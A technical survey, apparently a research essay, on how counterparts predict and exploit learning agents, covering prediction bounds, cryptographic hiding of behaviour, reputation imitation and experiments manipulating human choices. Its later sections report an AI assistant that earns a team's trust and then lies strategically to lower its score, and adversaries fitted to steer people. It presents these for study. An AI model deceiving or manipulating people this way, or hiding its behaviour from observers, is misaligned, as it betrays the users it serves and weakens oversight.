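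One of the two factors of 1/δ in the upper bound arises because candidates with a total weight of only about δ may disagree with all the others, in which case most moves reveal very little. The other comes from turning an average waiting time into a near-guarantee, since the proof allows for occasional waits far longer than average.

To get the 1/δ in the lower bound, Naor and Rothblum construct an agent that reveals its secret suddenly. With δ = 0.1, a fifth of the keys still possible would make Bob announce his key in the next round and every round after that. The rest would make him send a 0. As long as Eve has seen only zeros, the next message has a 20% chance of being an announcement, so she cannot predict it with 90% confidence. She has to wait until Bob announces his key or until enough rounds have passed to make a late announcement unlikely.

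The lower bound probably grows too slowly as ε shrinks. A learner could have 20 actions in ten pairs, with each bit of the secret making one action in a pair slightly more likely than the other. If the difference is a small multiple of ε, each move carries only about ε² bits of information about the secret. The counterpart has to work out most of the ten bits, which takes on the order of log|S|/ε² rounds, or 1,000 in the example, ignoring constant factors.

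The upper bound is also too high. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) reduces it to O(log|S|/(ε²δ)) with a much shorter proof, which adds up the prediction errors instead of tracking the entropy of the secret.

Their argument applies to the 1,024 candidates if the counterpart predicts with a weighted average of the candidates' predictions, starting with equal weights and updating them after each move. This average gives any record at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the true learner gives it. The expected sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the true learner's predictions and the average over all rounds is therefore at most ln 1,024, or about 6.9, however long the game lasts.

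The statistical distance in a round can exceed 0.1 only if the divergence in that round exceeds 0.02. The counterpart therefore makes errors this large in at most about 350 rounds (6.9/0.02) on average. If it picks its prediction round at random from the first 3,500, the chance of picking one of these rounds is at most 10%.

| Bound | Formula | Rounds before constants | Rounds with constants |
|---|---|---|---|
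| Lower bound, Naor and Rothblum | 1/δ + b/ε | 110 | not stated |
| Upper bound, Naor and Rothblum | b/(ε²δ²) | 100,000 | 6.4 million |
| Upper bound, method of Hirahara and Nanashima | b/(ε²δ) | 10,000 | 3,500 |

Here b is log₂|S|, which is 10. A finer list of a million candidates would raise b to about 20, which only doubles the upper bounds. If the counterpart has reason to think some candidates are more likely than others, the entropy of those beliefs replaces log|S| in Naor and Rothblum's bound.

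### When the learner uses its secret late

No fixed number of rounds is enough to predict every agent. If the counterpart always predicts after round 5,000, a learner can toss a fair coin for 5,000 rounds and only then begin to act on its secret, so the first 5,000 moves contain no information about it. The no-regret learner that Zhang and colleagues built to hide its payoffs similarly plays Right in every round until the counterpart's sacrifices reach a threshold.

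In Naor and Rothblum's method, the counterpart can deal with this because it knows the program. While the candidates all toss fair coins, they give the same odds for the next move, so the counterpart can stop and predict 50%. If they are about to act on their secrets, their predictions differ, so the counterpart keeps watching.

Naor and Rothblum concluded that a counterpart has to use its knowledge of the program in this way to decide when to stop. Hirahara and Nanashima point out that this is wrong, because stopping at a randomly chosen round also works. A learner can choose when to surprise the counterpart, but only in a limited number of rounds, and a round picked at random from a long enough stretch will probably not be one of them.

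### Random choices made after the start

The counterpart matches an observer who knows the learner's starting secret, but not one who also knows its later private states. Suppose the learner tosses a coin at the end of each round, stores the result privately and uses it to choose its next move. An observer who sees the stored result can predict that move with certainty. A counterpart that sees only moves can't do better than 50%, and neither can an observer who knows the starting secret but not the coin result.

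This matters if a learner changes its rule during the game, as Salmon's subjects seem to have done. If the starting secret determines when and how the rule changes, the bounds cover the change. If the learner instead decides at random in round 300 to change its rule, even an observer who knows the original rule has to infer the change from later moves. The counterpart can still match that observer, but both may predict badly for a while.

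Follow-the-perturbed-leader shows the same difference. If the learner draws its noise once, before play begins, the noise is part of the secret starting state, and the counterpart can gradually narrow it down. If the learner draws new noise every round, the counterpart can't infer the next draw from past moves and can at best predict the probability of each move.

### Situations the counterpart has not tried

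A counterpart can predict the next move accurately without knowing much about the learner. In the matching game, for example, the learner might use exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.1, or it might be a reinforcement learner with perfect memory that adds 0.1 to the log-odds of an action each time that action earns a point.

After the counterpart plays Left 100 times, either learner will play Left with a probability of about 99.99%, so the counterpart can predict the next move almost perfectly. But the whole run favours the true candidate by odds of only about 2 to 1. If the counterpart now plays Right 200 times, the exponential-weights learner will switch to Right. The other learner will almost certainly stay on Left, because it doesn't count earning nothing against an action. The learner almost never missed in the first 100 rounds, so the counterpart could not tell how it would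 react to a long series of misses.

Naor and Rothblum's guarantee covers only the learner's next move after the record that actually occurred. To plan a long exploitation, a counterpart also needs to know how the learner would have responded to a different record, and how it will respond many rounds after the counterpart changes its play.

The limit on total error gives the counterpart some protection if it keeps updating its predictions. The limit holds for any sequence of moves by the counterpart, including moves chosen in response to the learner's, so with 1,024 candidates, errors still exceed 0.1 in at most about 350 rounds on average. But the counterpart doesn't know when those rounds will come, and they may come just after it has changed its play to profit from its predictions. A learner that isn't on the list of candidates can cause errors in every round.

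### Enough data but too much computation

So far the counterpart has had unlimited computing power. It can easily keep track of 1,024 candidates, but the number doubles with every extra bit of secret. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, although log|S| is only 128.

Whether the counterpart can find a shortcut depends on whether *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute, but no efficient method can reverse them for more than a negligible share of inputs. A method is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but nearly all modern cryptography depends on them.

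If they do exist, we can build a *pseudorandom function*, whose outputs are quick to compute with a key. Without the key, no efficient test can tell the outputs from truly random ones with more than a negligible advantage, even if the tester chooses the inputs.

Suppose a player in the matching game feeds its 128-bit key and the full record of play into such a function every round, and plays Left if the output is 1 and Right if it is 0. Anyone who knows the key can predict every move. A counterpart with unlimited computing power can do the same after about 150 rounds. Each wrong key has a 1 in 2¹⁵⁰ chance of matching all 150 moves, so the chance that any of the 2¹²⁸ or so wrong keys matches them is about one in four million. But at a billion billion keys per second, trying every key would take about ten trillion years.

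*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) uses a standard argument to show that no efficient shortcut exists. Suppose an efficient counterpart could learn to predict the function's output on a new input. We could connect the counterpart to a black box containing either the keyed function or a truly random one, and compare its predictions with the box's answers. A truly random function's answer to a new input is independent of its earlier answers, so the predictions would be right only half the time. If they were right noticeably more often with the keyed function, we could efficiently tell the two functions apart, which is impossible by definition.

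The argument still works if the counterpart chooses the inputs, so probing doesn't help against this player. With most of the learners considered so far, the counterpart could get more informative moves by changing its own play. Here the moves already contain enough information, but the counterpart has no feasible way to use it.

An agent can use a pseudorandom function and still reveal how it learns. An exponential-weights learner could calculate its probability of Left as usual, then choose its move with a keyed function instead of a coin. An efficient counterpart couldn't distinguish it from an ordinary exponential-weights learner, so it could estimate the learning rate in the same number of rounds as before. The key would hide only the outcome of each simulated coin toss. To hide the learning rule, the learner would have to use the key to decide how it responds to experience. Whether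 it could do this and still learn well is a separate question.

Limits on computing power may also affect which situations the counterpart should observe. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that, if one-way functions exist, an efficient method can learn some families of functions only from examples drawn differently from the test cases. These families are specially constructed, but they show that a counterpart may sometimes need to probe in situations other than the ones it wants to predict.

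### Playing against a short random seed

Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, calculate how many points prediction is worth. In their game, the winner of each round gains 1 point and the loser loses 1. A player who tosses a fair coin every round cannot lose on average, but needs one random bit per round. They consider a player who must generate all its moves from fewer random bits than there are rounds.

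An opponent with unlimited computing power starts by listing every possible string of random bits, or *seed*. After each round it crosses out the seeds that would have produced a different move, and it plays against the move that most of the remaining seeds would produce next. If all of them would produce the same move, it wins the round. If they are evenly split, it wins nothing on average but eliminates half of them, which gives it one bit of information about the seed. Budinich and Fortnow show that the expected winnings plus the expected bits of information gained come to at least 1 in every round, including when the split is uneven.

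The opponent can eliminate no more bits than the seed contains, so its winnings have to make up the rest. Against a 128-bit seed in a game of 1,000 rounds, it wins at least 872 points on average. Naor and Rothblum describe the same choice between predicting and learning, but this result gives a more precise tradeoff between the two. The opponent here also wins points throughout the game, whereas theirs waits for a single round in which it can make a good prediction.

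The result changes if the opponent has to be efficient. When one-way functions exist, the player can stretch a short seed into a long sequence that looks random. The average amount an efficient opponent can win per round then falls faster than any fixed power of 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. Budinich and Fortnow prove that efficient players can safely rely on such short seeds if and only if one-way functions exist.

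### What becomes possible without one-way functions

If no one-way functions exist, the secrets of efficient agents are no safer than cryptographic keys. Naor and Rothblum prove that an efficient counterpart can then predict any efficient agent whose program it knows. (Their precise statement concerns functions that are hard to invert for infinitely many input sizes.)

The method runs the agent's program backwards instead of using a list of candidates. The program turns random numbers into a secret and a series of moves. If one-way functions do not exist, the counterpart can efficiently find random numbers that would have produced the observed moves. Running the program forwards on these numbers gives a secret that fits the observed moves, and repeating the process gives a sample of such secrets in nearly the right proportions.

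The counterpart then tests whether the predictions from most of the sampled secrets are close to their average. If they are, it picks one of the secrets and uses its prediction. If not, it watches another round, which again lowers the expected entropy. These tests are less precise than an exact comparison of all the candidates, so the number of rounds rises to order log|S|/(ε⁴δ²). For a 10-bit secret and ε = δ = 0.1, this is ten million rounds before constant factors, compared with 100,000 for the method with unlimited computing power.

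*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) applies this method to two-player zero-sum games, treating the opponent's random seed as its secret. The other player uses its safest strategy until it can predict the opponent, then plays the best response to the predicted move. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient player using this approach has an advantage over any efficient opponent whose seed grows more slowly than the number of rounds, provided that no action in the game is always at least as good as the others.

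The guaranteed advantage is small, however. The proof includes only the gain from a single well-predicted round, so the average advantage per round in a game of n rounds is of order 1/n. A counterpart with unlimited computing power can gain in proportion to the randomness its opponent lacks. Hubáček and colleagues leave open how much of that gain an efficient counterpart could get.

Hirahara and Nanashima also remove the requirement that the counterpart be given the agent's program. Their counterpart predicts by averaging over the outputs of random programs run for a limited time. An agent whose program and secret together take d bits to describe makes up at least about 2⁻ᵈ of this average, so by the same argument as for 1,024 candidates, the total prediction error is at most proportional to d. This limit grows with the length of the program's description as well as the length of the secret.

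Their method also works only if one-way functions do not exist, since otherwise the counterpart could not calculate the average efficiently. Even then, the computing time grows exponentially with the secret's *computational depth*, which measures how much less likely a time-limited computer is to produce the secret than an unlimited one. An efficient random process rarely produces secrets with large depth, so the method is fast for nearly all the secrets an efficient agent would choose.

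## Learning a player's type when its actions are seen through noise

In the reputation games that economists study, a long-lived player whose hidden *type* determines how it behaves meets a succession of short-lived opponents. The opponents see only noisy public signals of its actions, and they use the record of these signals to form beliefs about its type. A patient player can profit by imitating a type that its opponents consider very unlikely, but under fairly general conditions they eventually find out that it was imitating.

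*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) explains the theory with a game in which a firm chooses its effort while a customer chooses a product. Each cell of the payoff table gives the firm's payoff, then the customer's.

| | Customised product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm always earns 1 point more from low effort than from high effort. The customer prefers the customised product only if the chance of high effort is above one half. A *committed* firm exerts high effort in every round, while a *normal* firm maximises its own payoff. Customers see only whether past products turned out well, which happens two-thirds of the time with high effort and one-third with low effort. If customers knew the firm was normal, it would exert low effort in every round of the equilibrium and earn 1 per round.

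### Limiting the total forecast error

The argument that limited the counterpart's errors with 1,024 equally likely candidates also works for customers. Suppose they initially give the committed type a probability of μ, and the firm does exert high effort in every round. They then give any record of signals at least μ times its true probability, so the log ratio of the two probabilities is at most ln(1/μ). This log ratio is a sum with one term per round, and averaging it over the records that the firm could produce gives

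Σ E[D(pₜ‖qₜ)] ≤ ln(1/μ),

where pₜ is the true distribution of the signal in round t and qₜ is the customers' forecast. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, introduced this entropy argument into reputation theory. Fudenberg and Levine had obtained their 1992 result on noisy signals with more complicated tools.

With a prior of 1/100, the total expected error is at most ln 100, or about 4.61 nats (units of divergence measured with natural logarithms). A forecast is wrong by about 0.05 nats if it gives 65% to an event whose true probability is 50%, or 92% to one whose true probability is 99%. On average, then, errors of at least 0.05 nats can occur in at most about 92 rounds. This limit doesn't depend on which other types the customers consider possible. (The calculations here and any below without a named source are original.)

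Noise does not change this limit, but it means that the same error in forecasting signals corresponds to a larger error about actions. Suppose the firm always exerts high effort and a customer expects it half the time. The customer's forecasting error is 0.69 nats if effort is visible, but only 0.057 nats with the noisy signals above. The table shows the maximum and average number of rounds in which customers with a prior of 1/100 would still buy the standard product.

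| Firm's actual behaviour | Effort visible | Noisy signals |
|---|---|---|
| Always high effort | 6 | 81 |
| High effort two-thirds of the time | 81 | 740 |

A firm that exerts high effort two-thirds of the time earns 2⅓ per round instead of 2 once customers expect this. But its signals look more like those of a firm that slacks half the time, so customers take longer to recognise its behaviour.

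### What imitation is worth

The customers' forecasts improve in the same way whether the firm is committed or is a normal firm imitating a committed one. A normal firm that is willing to wait can therefore rely on customers to buy the customised product in nearly every round.

The discount factor δ measures its patience, because a point in the next round is worth δ points now. Mailath and Samuelson's general bound implies that, with these signals, the firm's average payoff in any equilibrium is at least

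2[1 − (1−δ) ln(1/μ)/0.0566],

as long as this is positive. For a prior of 1/100, the minimum is 1.84 if δ is 0.999. If δ is 0.99, it is only 0.37, which is no use to a firm that can get 1 by always slacking. With visible effort, a firm with the same δ of 0.99 could count on 1.87.

Good forecasts do not always produce such a guarantee. Mailath and Samuelson describe a purchase game in which the firm chooses its effort only after a customer decides to buy. In one equilibrium nobody buys, even though customers think the firm might be committed to high effort. The firm earns zero, and customers forecast every round's outcome perfectly but learn nothing about the firm, because it never has a chance to exert effort.

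### Why a false reputation fades

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that a normal firm cannot make customers believe forever that it may be committed. Under the conditions below, the probability they assign to its being committed converges to zero with probability 1 in every equilibrium.

The proof is by contradiction. The customers' belief that the firm is committed must eventually settle down, because they never expect it to rise or fall on average. Suppose it settles above zero. The signals must then have stopped distinguishing the two types, so customers must expect a normal firm to behave like a committed one. They therefore buy the customised product whatever the latest signal. The firm realises that one more bad signal would cost it almost nothing, so it slacks. But then the signals do distinguish the types, so the belief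 cannot have settled above zero.

This can take a long time, and the theorem gives no rate. If a normal firm slacks in 10% of rounds, customers need about 1,200 rounds to reach odds of 20 to 1 that it isn't committed. If it slacks in 1% of rounds, they need about 120,000.

It requires every signal to be possible after every action. If customers could see effort, a single low effort would reveal that the firm is normal, and they could punish it by buying the standard product from then on. A patient normal firm might therefore always exert high effort, and its false reputation could last forever. This problem does not arise if the committed type randomises between all its actions, because low effort then doesn't prove that the firm is normal.

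The signals must also *identify* the firm's behaviour, meaning that different mixtures of actions produce different distributions of signals. In the purchase game, customers who don't buy get no information about effort, so their belief can stay at its starting value.

Customers must have a unique best reply to the committed type's behaviour. Suppose that type chooses high effort at random half the time, which leaves customers indifferent between the products. If the signals are right 90% of the time and δ is 0.99, there is an equilibrium in which a normal firm also chooses high effort at random half the time, for ever. Customers are 63 percentage points more likely to buy the customised product after a good signal than after a bad one, which exactly offsets the firm's cost of effort. Because both types behave identically, customers can never tell them apart from the record.

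Finally, the committed type's action and the customers' best reply to it must not form an equilibrium of the one-round game. For example, a normal firm has no reason to depart from a reputation for low effort, because it would choose low effort anyway.

Cripps and colleagues extend the theorem to long-lived observers and to committed types that react to past signals according to a finite set of internal states. Their main proof assumes that the firm sees customers' choices and can therefore infer their beliefs. A follow-up, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004), extends the result to firms that cannot observe their own reputation.

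Reputations can fade even though the payoff guarantee holds. The guarantee applies to a sufficiently patient firm for a given prior, while the theorem describes long-run beliefs when the firm's patience is fixed. If δ is 0.999, the guarantee stays above 1 until the probability of commitment falls below about one in two trillion. By then the firm may have earned most of its discounted payoff.

### Replacing the player without telling anyone

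The customers become certain because the firm's type never changes. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, study what happens when the type can change. In the version that Mailath and Samuelson describe, a new firm replaces the old one with a small probability r after each round. The new firm's type is drawn afresh from the original prior, and customers don't see the replacement.

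However bad the record, a committed firm may have taken over in the last round. The customers' probability of commitment therefore cannot fall below rμ. A committed firm may also be replaced in turn, and the chance that it survives n more rounds is (1−r)ⁿ. If the current firm exerts high effort throughout those rounds, the forecast argument limits the customers' total error to

ln(1/(rμ)) + n ln(1/(1−r)).

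The first term is the cost of overcoming a bad record. The second grows with time because customers keep allowing for another replacement. Ekmekci and colleagues derive minimum payoffs for a normal firm at the start of the game and after any possible history. For the product game with noisy signals, a prior of 1/100 and δ = 0.999, their formulas give these values:

| Chance of replacement per round | Minimum at the start | Minimum after any history |
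|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.80 | 1.56 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.83 | 1.51 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| No replacement | 1.84 | none above 0 |

Frequent replacement weakens a reputation because past conduct is less informative about the present firm. If replacement is very rare, beliefs can fall so low that rebuilding the reputation takes a long time. As the firm becomes very patient and replacements become very rare, both minimums approach 2, provided that replacements do not become rare too quickly relative to the firm's patience.

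Customers can remain uncertain about a firm's type even though its reputation rises and falls. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Phelan in which customers see the firm's effort and the firm may be replaced. Low effort reveals that the firm was normal, but because it may since have been replaced, its successor, or the same firm pretending to be one, can rebuild a reputation. The firm does so with high effort, then exploits it with low effort at an unpredictable time.

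Replacement also makes it harder for an observer to forecast each new player. If a replacement happens once in 10,000 rounds on average and the true type always has a prior of 1/100, each replacement adds about 15 nats to the limit on total error. The observer can then have errors of 0.05 nats or more in up to about 300 rounds per replacement, compared with up to 92 rounds in the whole game when the type is fixed.

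### A prior that leaves out the truth

All these limits assume that the observer gives some probability to the true behaviour and interprets the signals correctly. Suppose customers think that a committed firm's products turn out well 70% of the time, but the true figure is 67%. A forecast based on that belief is wrong by d = 0.0026 nats per round, and the limit on total error over n rounds becomes ln(1/μ) + nd. If the prior μ is 1/100, errors of at least 0.05 nats can occur in about 92 rounds plus 5 of every 100 played, so they may never stop.

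In *The fragility of reputation effects*, Vong (2026) claims that such mistakes can do much more damage. In his main example, customers slightly overestimate how good a committed firm's products would be but understand a normal firm's signals correctly. Nothing the firm can do produces as many good signals as they expect from a committed firm, so they eventually conclude that it isn't committed. Vong concludes that, however small the mistake, a very patient normal firm can earn no more than it would if customers knew its type. With the signals used here, that would be 1 per round.

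The forecast argument seems to contradict this conclusion, at least in the example. If the firm always exerts high effort, then in the long run the customers' forecasts can be bad enough to make them buy the standard product in at most about 4.6% of rounds. A very patient firm should therefore earn at least 1.9. Customers may well stop believing in commitment, but only if they have another explanation for the good signals, which is that a normal firm is exerting high effort. A customer who believes that will also buy the customised product.

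Mailath and Samuelson present a result by Hu that supports the same conclusion. Customers in Hu's model see effort directly and also receive outside reports that gradually reveal the firm's type. If the reports are right 60% of the time, a very patient normal firm is still guaranteed a payoff of at least about 1.77, even though the reports alone would eventually convince customers that it is normal. The guarantee disappears if the reports are right more than about 78% of the time.

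A player can also exploit an observer's wrong model. Mailath and Samuelson describe work by Jehiel and Samuelson in which customers assume that every type of firm, including the normal one, chooses high effort with a fixed probability. A normal firm that is patient enough then exerts just enough effort to keep them buying the customised product. The customers stay uncertain about its type for ever because they never consider that it might be reacting to their beliefs.

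### When the type is a learning rule

A type can also be a learning rule together with its rate and starting state, like each of the 1,024 candidates. The limit on forecast errors still holds, even if nobody is playing an equilibrium, because its proof uses only the probabilities of records. It also holds if the counterpart sees the learner's moves through known noise, but the counterpart may then forecast what it will see accurately and still be badly wrong about the actual moves. For example, if one move in three is misreported, the reported moves of a learner that always plays Left differ by only 0.057 nats per move from those of a learner that tosses a coin.

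The theorem on fading reputations does not carry over directly to a learner that follows a fixed rule. A normal firm reveals itself because it knows what customers expect and gains by departing from it, but such a learner has no similar incentive. In the endless run of Left, for example, the counterpart's belief can stay divided forever between a fast learner and a slow one. The extension to types with finitely many internal states does not cover exponential weights either, because the payoff difference m can take any whole-number value.

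The payoff guarantee also doesn't automatically protect an agent that imitates another learning rule. The customers in these models play only one round and respond to their forecast, whereas a counterpart that plays many rounds may give up some payoff to test the agent, even when it is nearly sure which rule it faces. Cripps and colleagues note this possibility when they extend their theorem to long-lived observers, and they have to add an assumption about the observer's strategy to deal with it.

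## Exploiting human learners with a fitted model of their choices

Fitting a model to a learner's moves often fails to recover the true learning rule, but a counterpart may only need to predict how the learner will respond. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested whether such predictions are good enough to manipulate people. They fitted a recurrent neural network to recorded human choices, trained a second program to manipulate the network, and used that program on new people.

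### Practising on a model

Like the networks Ji-An and colleagues fitted, this network predicts each choice from an internal state, and it also takes in what is currently on the screen. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had proposed such networks because the usual models of choice make specific assumptions about learning and may fit badly when those assumptions are wrong. For the manipulation experiments, Dezfouli and colleagues used networks with only 3 to 10 units.

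The manipulating program, or adversary, is a reinforcement-learning agent, which improves by trial and error. In one task it trained for up to 900,000 steps, which would be too slow with human volunteers. It practised instead on the fitted network, whose weights stayed fixed.

When the adversary is used on a real person, the network receives that person's choices and rewards instead of generating its own choices. It updates its state after each choice and reward, and the adversary uses this state to select what the person experiences next. The network's weights approximate how people in general learn, and its state tracks this person's learning so far.

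### Steering a choice between two squares

In the first task, a person repeatedly chooses between a square on the left and one on the right. A smiley face means the choice earned a cent, and a sad face means it earned nothing. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each square will pay. It tries to make the person choose one of them, the target, as often as possible over 100 trials. It has to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it can't simply assign more rewards to the target.

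People see only the result for the square they chose, so the adversary can waste the other square's rewards by assigning them when the person is unlikely to look. If it placed all 25 on trials where the person had an 80% chance of choosing the target, the person would find only five of them on average. (This calculation, and every other one in this section for which no source is named, is original.)

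Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to the choices of 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. Those 157 chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal numbers of rewards. In simulations, the adversary typically began by rewarding the target on every trial, then rewarded it only some of the time to save rewards. If the network chose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. If the network tended to switch back after an unrewarded choice, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after the network had left it.

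The network chose the target 76.4% of the time, more often than people did, so about three-quarters of the adversary's advantage carried over to real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the gap may have arisen because the people they tested differed from those who supplied the training data. The adversary may also have led people into situations rare in that data, where the network's predictions were worse. Dezfouli and colleagues kept the networks small to reduce this problem. When a manipulation falls short, they also suggest fitting the network again to the new choices and repeating the process.

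The 70% figure measures control over people's choices and doesn't show that they lost money. Choosing the same square every time would have earned 25 cents, whichever square it was, so a person whom the adversary kept on the target square could earn as much as one who always chose the other.

### Prediction without the name of the rule

Equal choice is also a weak baseline, because a simple schedule might beat it without any model. Dan and Loewenstein (2019) devised this task in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* for a competition between schedules based on quantitative models and schedules based on psychological rules of thumb. When they announced the competition, they compared several schedules on a simulated Q-learner, a running-average learner of the kind described earlier. The table shows how often the learner chose the target under each schedule.

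| Basis of the schedule | Set in advance | Adjusted after each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, the true rule | 64% | 70% |
| CATIE, a different model of choice | 53% | 52% |
| Rule of thumb | 55% | not tested |

The rule of thumb relies on first impressions, giving the target action all its rewards at the start and the other action all its rewards at the end. A schedule based on the wrong model did slightly worse than this rule, even when the program could react to every choice.

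Dezfouli and colleagues tested their method on the same kind of learner. They fitted a network to 1,000 simulated Q-learners and trained an adversary against it, without building in the Q-learning rule. The adversary got the true Q-learner to choose the target 73.4% of the time, about as good as the 70% that Dan and Loewenstein achieved by training on the correct rule, so leaving out the rule did not make the adversary less effective in this case.

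The adversary needed to be trained against a network fitted to the right kind of learner. The adversary trained for people got a Q-learner to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, and the one trained for Q-learners got the network fitted to people to choose it 58.1% of the time. Both rates are close to the rule of thumb's, so the adversaries must have relied on details of how each kind of learner responds.

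To exploit a learner, a counterpart needs a fitted network that predicts the learner's choices accurately, but only for the experiences the counterpart's plan will produce. The counterpart doesn't have to write the learning rule as a formula or separate the learning rate from the randomness of choice. An explicit rule can work with less data, but only if it is close to correct.

Dezfouli and colleagues didn't test the rule-of-thumb schedule on people, so their experiment can't show how much the network added. If the schedule worked as well on people as it did on the simulated Q-learner, it would account for 5 of the 20 percentage points.

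### Causing mistakes and winning trust

The second experiment used a go/no-go task, in which people press the space bar for one kind of shape and hold back for another. Of the 350 trials, 90% called for a press. The adversary could change the order of the shapes but not the number of each kind, and it tried to cause as many mistakes as possible.

Dezfouli and colleagues fitted this network to 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order. They tested the adversary on 139 others, who made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The difference is small but statistically clear (p < 0.001). In both groups, they included only people who made fewer than 32 mistakes.

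Here the adversary received no information about the person's responses. People in the training data had made more mistakes on no-go trials as the task went on, so the adversary placed more of these trials near the end. It still spread them out, since putting them close together would have kept people alert. An experimenter might have found a similar order from a graph of mistakes over time.

The third experiment was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a human investor received 20 units and chose how many to invest. The experimenter tripled the investment and gave it to the adversary, which returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. The investor would break even if the adversary returned a third.

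The training data came from 232 people who played against random repayments. Dezfouli and colleagues then trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. They trained a second to equalize the two players' total earnings and tested it on 155. The first adversary earned significantly more than random repayments or the second adversary did. The second produced a significantly smaller gap in earnings than either alternative (p < 0.001 in each case).

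The selfish adversary typically repaid generously at first, then sharply cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. If the person invested very little in an early round, the adversary returned up to 75% to encourage larger investments. The fair adversary also had to encourage investment, because the players cannot earn equal amounts in a round if the person invests less than 5 units. The person then keeps more than 15 units, while the adversary receives less than 15 even if it returns nothing.

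Both adversaries clearly influenced people in the intended direction, but random repayment is a weak baseline for earnings because it returns half of the tripled investment on average. A trustee that always returned 25% would earn more unless people cut their investments by over a third. Showing that the selfish adversary needed its model of investors would require comparing it with simple low-repayment rules like this one.

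### An assistant that turns against its team

The manipulation in these three experiments began immediately. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) instead gave people time to form an opinion of an AI assistant before it began to mislead them. They recruited 25 teams of three university students to answer 25 rounds of trivia questions with the assistant's help.

In each round, the students answered alone, saw the assistant's answer and discussed the question. Each student then divided influence points among the three students and the assistant. The team's score was the number of points given to members who had answered correctly, so students did best by learning whom to trust.

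For the first ten rounds, the assistant answered with 75% accuracy. For the last 15, it chose when to lie in order to reduce the team's score. When it lied, it gave the same answer as the most accurate student so far, if that student was wrong. It would lose the team's trust if it lied too often, so it used one of two models to predict how the students would allocate their points.

The cognitive model treats trust as a random quantity whose average, after s correct answers and f wrong ones, is

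(1 + aₛs) / (2 + aₛs + a_f f).

Here aₛ and a_f measure how strongly a person reacts to successes and failures. After eight correct answers and two wrong ones, average trust is 0.75 if both weights are 1, but 0.56 if failures count three times as much. The model has separate weights for trust in people and trust in the assistant, and it rescales each student's trust values to add up to 1. Musaffar and colleagues estimated the weights for each team after round 10. By then, an assistant with 75% accuracy would have made only two or three mistakes on average, so there was very little evidence of how the team reacted to mistakes.

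The other model was a small neural network trained on an initial dataset. It predicted each student's allocation from the round number, who was right in the current round, and everyone's accuracy in the previous five rounds. Although these inputs came from the team under attack, Musaffar and colleagues did not refit the model to that team.

They compared each team's score during the attack with a projection from its first ten rounds. The 12 teams that faced the cognitive model scored below the projection, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The drop was larger and significant for the 13 teams that faced the machine-learned model (p < 0.01), and the difference between the two attacks was also significant (p < 0.05).

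With only 12 teams, p = 0.12 is not good evidence that the cognitive attack was harmless. A before-and-after test of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the average drop is at least about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the teams' changes. The attack could easily have done moderate damage without producing a significant result.

The result for the machine-learned attack is good evidence that the teams did worse, but not that the assistant's ability to predict their trust was the cause. If a team gives the assistant a quarter of its points, and the assistant goes from being right 75% of the time to always being wrong, the team immediately loses 19% of the maximum score, even if the assistant has no model of the team's trust. To measure what the models added, Musaffar and colleagues would have needed a comparison group whose assistant lied without using a model. A second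 group, whose assistant behaved normally for all 25 rounds, would have shown whether scores change over time for other reasons.

Their tests on language models are another reason for caution. They gave four language models the recorded answers and discussions from the human games and asked them to allocate the points. All four scored significantly lower in the attack rounds, although the attacker had planned its lies using models of how people allocate trust. The language models may allocate trust much as people do, or the lies may have been likely to harm almost anyone who trusted the assistant somewhat.

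The comparison between the two attacks avoids part of this problem, since both assistants lied. But the attackers differed in other ways. The attacker with the cognitive model planned to the end of the game and tried to maximise the damage relative to a team with no assistant, with an adjustment to discourage too many lies. The attacker with the network looked five rounds ahead and tried to minimise the team's score. Its advantage could have come from either of these differences or from better predictions.

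When Musaffar and colleagues left out one team at a time and predicted its allocations from the others, the network had the smallest average error. The cognitive model did worse than assuming that everyone received equal influence. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Musaffar and colleagues describe the gap between the models more cautiously and say that the cognitive model is not far behind.

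The students responded to the machine-learned attack by giving the assistant's answers fewer points as the rounds went on, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this distrust came too late to prevent significant harm.

### Data about people and data about one person

None of these attackers had to study its target for hundreds of rounds, because most of them had already learned from other people.

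| Experiment | Data used to fit the model | Rounds with the target before manipulation | Rounds of manipulation | What the adversary knew about the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 other people, 100 choices each | 0 | 100 | Choices and rewards so far |
| Go/no-go | 770 other people, 350 trials each | 0 | 350 | Nothing |
| Trust game | 232 other people, 10 rounds each | 0 | 10 | Investments and repayments so far |
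| Team, cognitive model | The target team's first 10 rounds | 10 | 15 | Who had been right in every round |
| Team, machine-learned model | An initial dataset | 10 | 15 | Who had been right in recent rounds |

In the team experiment, the ten honest rounds also gave the assistant a chance to earn the trust that it later exploited, so even an attacker that started with a perfect model of the team might have benefited from them.

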